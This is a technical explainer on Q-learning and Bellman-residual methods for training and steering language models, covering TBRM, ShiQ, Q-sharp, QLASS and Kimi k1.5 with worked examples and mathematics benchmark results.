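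### Old data

In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) asked which policy-gradient updates would leave an optimal policy unchanged if the data came from another policy. Without a KL term, only updates that weight each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies can leave it unchanged. Suppose a model already writes AA every time but trains on a file with equal numbers of all four answers. BA and BB earn 0.8, more than the file's average of 0.65, so an unweighted update pushes the model back towards starting with B.

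A KL term removes the problem. At the soft optimum with β = 0.5, the penalised reward is 0.760 for all four answers. AA has a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.240, and AB has a reward of 0 plus 0.760 for being rarer than in the reference. Subtracting the average gives zero for every answer, whatever the mix in the file, so the update leaves the model unchanged. Cao and colleagues prove that this update, which resembles GRPO's, is proportional to the gradient of the variance of penalised rewards among answers to the same prompt. It has the same solution as minimising a squared Bellman residual summed over each answer, so on old data the update fits values, even though it looks like a policy gradient.

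Like the token-level reading of DPO, the result fails if a tool returns random output. Its guarantee for limited data also requires the recorded data to cover every policy the model might adopt. Lowering the baseline by a constant relaxes this requirement because it encourages the model to imitate the recorded answers, much as offline Q-learning methods stay close to their data.

The idea of fitting such a condition on any data dates from 2017, the year of Schulman and colleagues' proof, when *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced path consistency learning. This method trains a policy and a value function to agree along stretches of both new and replayed experience. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a squared error that covers a whole answer and needs no critic. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) uses a squared difference of log-probabilities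 whose average gradient on fresh data is the gradient of the KL divergence.

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows that these regressions differ from a policy gradient on old data only in lacking a probability ratio. The gradient of the penalised return contains this ratio, which is the trained model's probability of an answer divided by that of the model that wrote it. The regressions match the gradient only when both models are the same. Large training systems rarely meet this condition strictly, because the software that generates text can assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, even with identical weights.

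Leaving out the ratio avoids its noise, and a model that can represent the target policy will reach it either way, but a more limited model may learn a worse policy without the ratio. For example, a model might open with A half the time and be unable to tell whether the first token was A or B when it chooses the second. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference, it maximises the penalised return by writing A second 73 per cent of the time. A regression on a dataset where nine in ten answers open with A would give 86 per cent, because it weights situations by how often they occur in the dataset rather than how often the model will meet them. Zhang has not yet tested the method at scale, so it is unknown how much this difference matters for a large language model.

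## Q-values in the training and decoding of reasoning models

KLQ, which replaced PPO's loss with a squared error, was applied only to short answers from a billion-parameter model. Reasoning models are a harder test because their answers can run to thousands of tokens and the only reward is usually a check on the final result. In *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such models on mathematics with a loss that treats the model's own logits as Q-values. Their method, TBRM, uses no critic, clipping or probability ratios, and can learn from a single answer per problem.

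### One residual for the whole answer

TBRM revives Bellman residual minimisation, an idea from 1985. A Bellman residual is the gap between a Q-value and its target. Q-learning holds the target fixed during an update and moves only the estimate, whereas residual minimisation follows the gradient of the squared gap through both. In the two-state example where Q-learning diverged, with values of w and 2w and no rewards, the residual is w − 1.98w = −0.98w. A step down the gradient of half its square multiplies w by 0.904, compared with 1.098 under Q-learning, so repeated steps shrink w towards zero, its correct value.

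For a language model, let ℓ(s,a) be the logit of token a and let L(s) be log Σ exp ℓ(s,a), summed over the vocabulary, so that log π(a|s) = ℓ(s,a) − L(s). As in Ψ-learning, β times a logit is a soft Q-value for a reward that includes β log π_ref, and βL(s) is the value of the state. The residual for one token is then

βℓ(s,a) − [ r + β log π_ref(a|s) + βL(s′) ] = β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + βL(s) − βL(s′) − r

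Now add up the residuals over an answer y. Each intermediate L appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and L is zero after the last token. What remains is

βL(start) + β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)

TBRM minimises the square of this sum, averaged over answers. The reward enters the sum only as a total, so individual tokens don't need their own rewards.

The table shows the residuals in the two-token language with β = 0.5, a uniform reference and a model whose logits all start at zero.

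| Answer | Residual of the first token | Residual of the second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | −0.653 | −0.653 |
| AB | 0 | +0.347 | +0.347 |
| BA | 0 | −0.453 | −0.453 |
| BB | 0 | −0.453 | −0.453 |

If the loss squared each residual separately, the first update would change only the logits for the second token. Squaring the sum changes the logits for both tokens. The negative sum for AA makes both of its tokens more likely, and the positive sum for AB makes both of its tokens less likely. Tokens within a single answer therefore get the same credit, as in GRPO, and differences between them emerge only as the model fits many answers together. At the soft optimum, all four sums are zero.

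This is the squared error that gave a policy gradient in the previous section, except that βL(start) replaces the separately learned V. On answers from the current model, TBRM's gradient therefore contains a REINFORCE update on the penalised reward. Unlike a policy gradient, TBRM has the same solution when trained on old answers.

### Double sampling

Residual minimisation is known to be biased when the next state is random. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1 with equal chance. Its correct Q-value is 0.5, yet every sampled residual is 0.5 in size, giving a squared loss of 0.25. Training can lower that loss by wrongly giving the two next states more similar values. Kang and Jang (2025), in *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*, give the excess loss as γ² times the variance of the next state's value. An unbiased estimate needs two independent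 samples of the next state from the same state and action, which an agent cannot get if it experiences each moment only once. One remedy is to train a second function to predict the next state's value and use its squared error to estimate and subtract the variance.

Text generation needs no remedy because the next state is the old text plus the new token, so a second sample of the next state would be identical to the first and the variance is zero. This no longer holds once a tool or a person gives unpredictable replies, and the same limit applies to DPO's token-level interpretation.

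Values can be poor even when the Bellman residual is small. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, prove that for linear value functions the squared residual bounds the squared error in the values, but the guarantee weakens as (1 − γ)² shrinks and vanishes at γ = 1, the usual setting for text. They also cite earlier findings that errors can cancel in finite data and that the residual is a poor guide unless the data resemble what the best policy would do.

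Adding the residuals before squaring them helps with part of this. If each of 2,000 tokens has a residual of 0.001 with the same sign, the squares add up to only 0.002, which looks like a nearly perfect fit. But the residuals themselves add up to 2, twice the reward for a correct answer, and the square of that sum is 4. TBRM's loss therefore penalises the slow build-up of error that makes one-step methods fail on long tasks. Yuan and colleagues prove that the model's shortfall in penalised reward is at most twice its average summed residual, measured on answers from the optimal policy or from the model itself, whichever is larger.

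### What the convergence theorem assumes

Training data may come from neither of those policies, so the proof has to connect them to the data. The theorem states that TBRM comes close to the best KL-penalised policy, whatever model wrote the answers, under these conditions:

- The network can represent the optimal soft Q-values exactly.
- Each action fully determines the next state.
- The answers are independent samples from one source.
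- Training gets close to the lowest loss the network can reach.
- The logits are bounded and change smoothly with the weights.

The shortfall is then at most of the order of

√( H C ( optimisation error + H²d/N ) )

where H is the length of an answer, d is the number of weights, N is the number of answers, and C measures how badly the data cover the states and tokens that the network's possible policies would reach.

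Earlier theory suggested that a loss on whole answers would do worse with a larger mismatch between whole answers, which is a product of one probability ratio per token. Yuan and colleagues show that it is enough to count the mismatch at each separate step. In a game this is a large improvement, because many routes lead to the same state. In text, the state is everything written so far, so only one route leads to it, and the mismatch at the last token is the same as the mismatch between whole answers. If each token contributes a factor of only 1.01, a 2,048-token answer has a C of about 700 million.

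The other term is no more reassuring. With 1.5 billion weights, 2,048 tokens and the roughly 97,000 answers of one of the training runs described below, H²d/N is about 6 × 10¹⁰. The theorem identifies the solution that training would reach with enough old data, but it doesn't provide a useful estimate of how much data a real model would need.

Missing coverage does the same harm here as in DPO. On a file that contains only AA and BA, a model with βL(start) = 1 has a loss of zero if it writes AA 25 per cent of the time and BA 17 per cent. It can still write AB, the worst answer, nearly all of the remaining 58 per cent of the time.

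### Tests on mathematics problems

The experiments trained two models that already specialised in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on about 17,400 competition problems with whole-number answers. Each of the 760 training steps used 128 problems and allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens. PPO used one answer per problem and GRPO used four, so TBRM was run once with one answer and once with four. The table gives the percentage of problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved on six tests.

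| Test | Before training | PPO, 1 answer | TBRM, 1 answer | GRPO, 4 answers | TBRM, 4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 10.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| AIME25 | 2.8 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| AMC23 | 31.6 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| MATH500 | 67.4 | 76.4 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Minerva Math | 13.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.3 | 39.3 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
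| Average | 25.8 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 44.1 | 45.4 |

TBRM's average is 1.3 points above GRPO's with four answers per problem and 1.0 point above PPO's with one, although PPO did better on AIME24. On the smaller model, TBRM also averaged higher than PPO (33.8 against 32.9) and GRPO (35.3 against 34.6), but it scored below both on OlympiadBench and 0.2 points below GRPO on AIME25.

These margins are small. Each AIME24 score averages 32 attempts, but the test has only 30 problems, so a lead of 1.6 points is about half a problem. Each MATH500 score comes from one attempt at each of 500 problems, which gives it a standard error of nearly 2 points. PPO's policy also used its software's recommended learning rate, while TBRM used one at least twice as high and had a separate setting for one of its runs. The results are good evidence that TBRM can match PPO and GRPO at this size, but weaker evidence that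 it beats them.

The reductions in memory and time are clearer. With one answer per problem, TBRM took 22.5 per cent less time than PPO. It also needed a third less GPU memory because it has no critic. Its steps were 3.1 times as fast as those of GRPO with four answers per problem, though its average score was about 1 point lower.

The experiments don't test whether TBRM can learn from off-policy data, the property that most distinguishes it from a policy gradient. At every step the current model wrote new answers, and training used them for one update. On such data the loss is close to that of REINFORCE with a baseline. The KL penalty also had little weight. With β = 0.002, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by e⁵⁰⁰, so the penalty hardly restrains it.

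### The value at the start of an answer

TBRM's baseline, βL(start), is computed from logits that pretraining did not train to represent values. If a correct answer earns 1, the baseline should be close to 1 for any problem that the reference model sometimes solves. At β = 0.002, this requires L(start) to be close to 500. Pretraining does not push the logits towards that level, since adding a constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. As long as the baseline is near zero, training reinforces correct answers and hardly penalises wrong ones.

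*ShiQ* addresses the same mismatch. Suppose the reward is always zero, so that the reference is already optimal. If its logits have an L of 12 at one position and 2 at the next, a one-step loss with β = 0.5 finds an error of 5 and starts changing a model that needs no change. ShiQ ("shifted Q") therefore measures each L from the reference model's own value, L_ref. It also carries the reward from the end of the answer to every position directly. For an answer with one final reward and no discount, its loss is the sum, over all positions t, of

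[ r(y) − β log( π(rest of y) / π_ref(rest of y) ) − β( L(s_t) − L_ref(s_t) ) ]²

Here "rest of y" means everything from position t onwards. The first term in the sum is TBRM's loss with the shifted value. The other terms train a value for every unfinished text. TBRM leaves these values undetermined because they cancel in its loss. For the second token of AA at the soft optimum, the three parts are 1, −0.283 and −0.717, which sum to 0.

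The extra terms are useful when rewards arrive before the end of a task. In a five-by-five grid with a reward of 4 on one square and 3 at the exit, ShiQ consistently found both rewards. DPO and a contrastive policy-gradient method, which compare whole routes, found only the one at the exit. ShiQ, which uses the position of each reward, also beat both methods on multi-turn tasks where a language model must call software functions. On single-turn requests, it did about as well as the contrastive method and earned higher rewards than DPO, without needing paired answers.

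*ShiQ* tested models with 7 billion parameters on recorded answers only, so it supplies the offline evidence that TBRM lacks. That evidence is narrow because, on the single-turn tasks, a reward model scored the outputs for 128 prompts at each check, and no people judged them.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI estimated the value at the start in a third way when it trained Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released in January 2025. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the loss has the same form as TBRM's, but a soft maximum over the rewards of several sampled answers replaces βL(start). This avoids relying on the logits, but it needs several answers per problem and can be far off on hard ones. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the correct value at TBRM's β of 0.002 is 1 + 0.002 × log 0.01 = 0.99. Four samples will all be wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the estimate will then be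 about 0. Yuan and colleagues doubt the accuracy of such estimates for this reason, but they did not compare TBRM with Kimi's loss in their experiments.

### Steering a model with a separate Q-function

A Q-function can also improve a language model's answers without changing the model. In 2022 Charlie Snell and colleagues introduced implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which adapts implicit Q-learning (IQL) to text. ILQL learns Q-values and state values from a fixed set of conversations. To generate text, it adds a multiple of Q − V to the log-probabilities of an ordinary language model. Suppose the language model gives A and B a 50 per cent chance each of being the opening token. If their Q-values are 1 and 0.8 and the multiple is 5, the odds become e to 1, which gives A a 73 per cent chance. In dialogue tests, ILQL collected more reward than earlier offline methods, but it still learned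 its values by bootstrapping.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, removed the bootstrapping. Their method, pronounced "Q-sharp", relies on the linear form of the soft Bellman equation that Todorov found. When each token fully determines the next state,

exp( Q*(s,a)/β ) = the average of exp( r/β ) over the reference model's own ways of finishing the answer

The optimal soft Q-value therefore depends only on what the reference would do, although it describes a better policy. To collect training data, the reference finishes partly written answers and a checker marks the results. A small network then learns to predict the distribution of rewards from each point. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the target is the recorded reward, which never changes during training. Since the target contains no estimate, errors can't build up from one estimate to the next.

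Where the reward is 1 or 0, the network only has to output p, the probability that the reference will finish correctly, which makes it an outcome reward model of the kind described in the first section. The guided model multiplies the reference's probability for each token by 1 − p + p exp(1/β). At the β of 0.1 used in the experiments, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, so the factor is nearly proportional to p unless p is tiny. By Bayes' rule, the guided model's outputs then have roughly the same distribution as the reference's correct outputs.

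The average must be taken over exp(r/β), because averaging the plain rewards gives the wrong policy. An earlier method, controlled decoding (CD), adjusts the reference model's probabilities using that model's ordinary Q-values, which are averages of plain rewards. In the two-token language with β = 0.1, these Q-values are 0.5 for an opening A and 0.8 for an opening B, so CD opens with A only 5 per cent of the time. The soft optimum opens with A 79 per cent of the time, because it accounts for the guidance also improving the second token.

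On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Q♯ with a one-billion-parameter value network raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 69.1 to 78.4 per cent. CD reached 77.8 per cent, but its KL divergence from the reference model was 6.4, compared with 2.7 for Q♯. Most of the gain in accuracy thus comes from having a value function, while the soft values keep the model closer to the reference. A one-billion-parameter value network also raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B on harder problems from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent, and a three-billion-parameter one raised it to 64.1.

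A synthetic task suggests where such guidance is most useful. The model is given a star-shaped graph and must output the path from the centre to a specified end point. Models trained on next-token prediction learn to pick the first step at random and then follow that arm, so with five arms they are right a fifth of the time. REINFORCE did not correct this shortcut, and DPO reduced accuracy to zero. Q♯ and CD both reached close to perfect accuracy. One early token determines whether the path is right, and a separate value network can learn which arm to choose without the language model first having to unlearn the shortcut.

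Without bootstrapping, the network can underestimate Q-values when success is rare. If the reference model would finish correctly once in 1,000 attempts, the soft Q-value at β = 0.1 is 0.31. But if the training data contain no successes and the network predicts a probability of zero, the computed value is 0. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the guided model write the first part of each training answer before the reference model takes over, which produces more promising unfinished texts. They found no major gain after two rounds.

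### Searching over an agent's steps

In *QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025), an action is a whole step by an agent, such as a line of reasoning followed by the command "cool lettuce with fridge 1". The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, first imitates expert examples. It then explores each training task several times, and the attempts form a tree whose branches share their early steps. Only the ends of the branches have rewards. The values of earlier steps are calculated with the Bellman equation for Q*, taking the maximum over the steps the agent tried. A network learns to predict these values, and at test time the agent proposes several candidate steps and carries out the one with the highest predicted value.

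A tree containing AA, AB and BA gives an opening A the value 1 and an opening B the value 0.8. These values equal Q*, even though half the attempts that began with A failed. Because the backup uses recorded outcomes, it doesn't carry a network's errors from one step to the next. It also immediately gives every step in the tree a value, however far that step is from the end.

On unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, QLASS scored 82.8, compared with 67.2 for the imitating agent. Making six complete attempts and using the true reward to pick the best scored only 69.4. The advantage was smaller in a simulated web shop, at 70.3 against 67.9. Lin and colleagues also used their values to select new training data. Values computed from the maximum gave better results than values computed by averaging the outcomes below each step.

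### Is the vocabulary too large for a maximum?

Taking a maximum over single tokens is easy because, as the first section noted, a language model already computes a number for each one. The normalising sum in its softmax is the soft maximum that TBRM and ShiQ use. A hard maximum over 150,000 logits takes about 150,000 comparisons, while a 7-billion-parameter model performs around 14 billion operations to produce those logits, so the maximum adds roughly a thousandth of one per cent to the computation. Q-learning's small role in language models is commonly explained by the difficulty of taking a maximum over so many actions, but this explanation fails when each action is a single token.

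A separate value network can add significant computation, depending on its design. Zhou and colleagues compared a network that outputs values for the whole vocabulary at once with one that reads the text plus a single candidate token and outputs one value. The second was about 1 percentage point more accurate, but it needs a separate evaluation for every candidate. The first also worked, so this extra computation is avoidable.

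Two better arguments also start from the number of actions. The first is that taking the largest of many noisy values leads to overestimation, which probably did harm the early chatbots trained with plain Q-learning. Weighting the soft maximum by the reference's probabilities greatly reduces this overestimation, as the section on the KL penalty explained. The second argument, made by Lin and colleagues, is that a large vocabulary produces a huge number of possible sequences to explore. This is true, but it also applies to PPO and GRPO. Those methods still work because a pretrained model already concentrates on plausible text, and a Q-learning method that starts from the same model has the same advantage.

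TBRM shows that the soft version does not require a maximum over whole answers, which is impossible to compute. In TBRM's loss, the value at the start is a single number to be fitted, so the sum over all answers need not be computed.

### Likelier obstacles

*ShiQ* names three features of language models that a direct copy of DQN would ignore, including their memory demands and their initialisation. Actor-critic methods with paired critics can use up to five networks, and even a single target network would add a third large model to the one being trained and the reference model. A pretrained model is also an excellent initial policy but not a sensible initial Q-function, so early updates may damage what it learned in pretraining while correcting values that do not affect its answers. Policy-gradient methods can use the pretrained model as it is.

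The third is bootstrapping with a reward that comes only at the end. With a one-step loss, as in the table, the reward would take 2,048 updates to reach the first token of a 2,048-token answer, but TBRM's entire training run had only 760. Errors would also build up along the way, as Park and colleagues found on long robot tasks. Yuan and colleagues conjecture that the instability of repeated bootstrapping has kept value-based methods out of language-model training.

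They support it with a simple example. Two answers earn 1 and 0, β is 0.1, and the model can express only two sets of logits, its old ones (0, 0) and the optimal (10, 0). If training freezes the old value of the starting state while it fits the rest, as Q-learning would, the loss is 100 at (0, 0) and about 173 at (10, 0), so the model stays at (0, 0). If the value can change together with the logits, the losses are 100 and 0. A real network could move between the two in small steps, so the example proves only that freezing the value can keep a limited model from reaching the optimum.

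The designs that work are consistent with this diagnosis, because none of them trains a network on one-step targets taken from its own earlier estimates. TBRM and ShiQ carry the final reward directly to the tokens they train, Q♯ learns from completed answers, and QLASS computes its values from a finished tree.

Their scale is still modest. TBRM trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on four GPUs, with answers far shorter than a modern reasoning model writes. ShiQ also went up to 7 billion, and QLASS to 13 billion. Q♯ used a 70-billion-parameter model but trained only the small network beside it. The Qwen team's policy-gradient experiments, by comparison, took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. Kimi k1.5 is the exception, a reasoning model that a company trained with a squared loss of this family and released. However, that loss estimates the value from sampled rewards, so it has the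 least to do with learning Q-values of any in the family.
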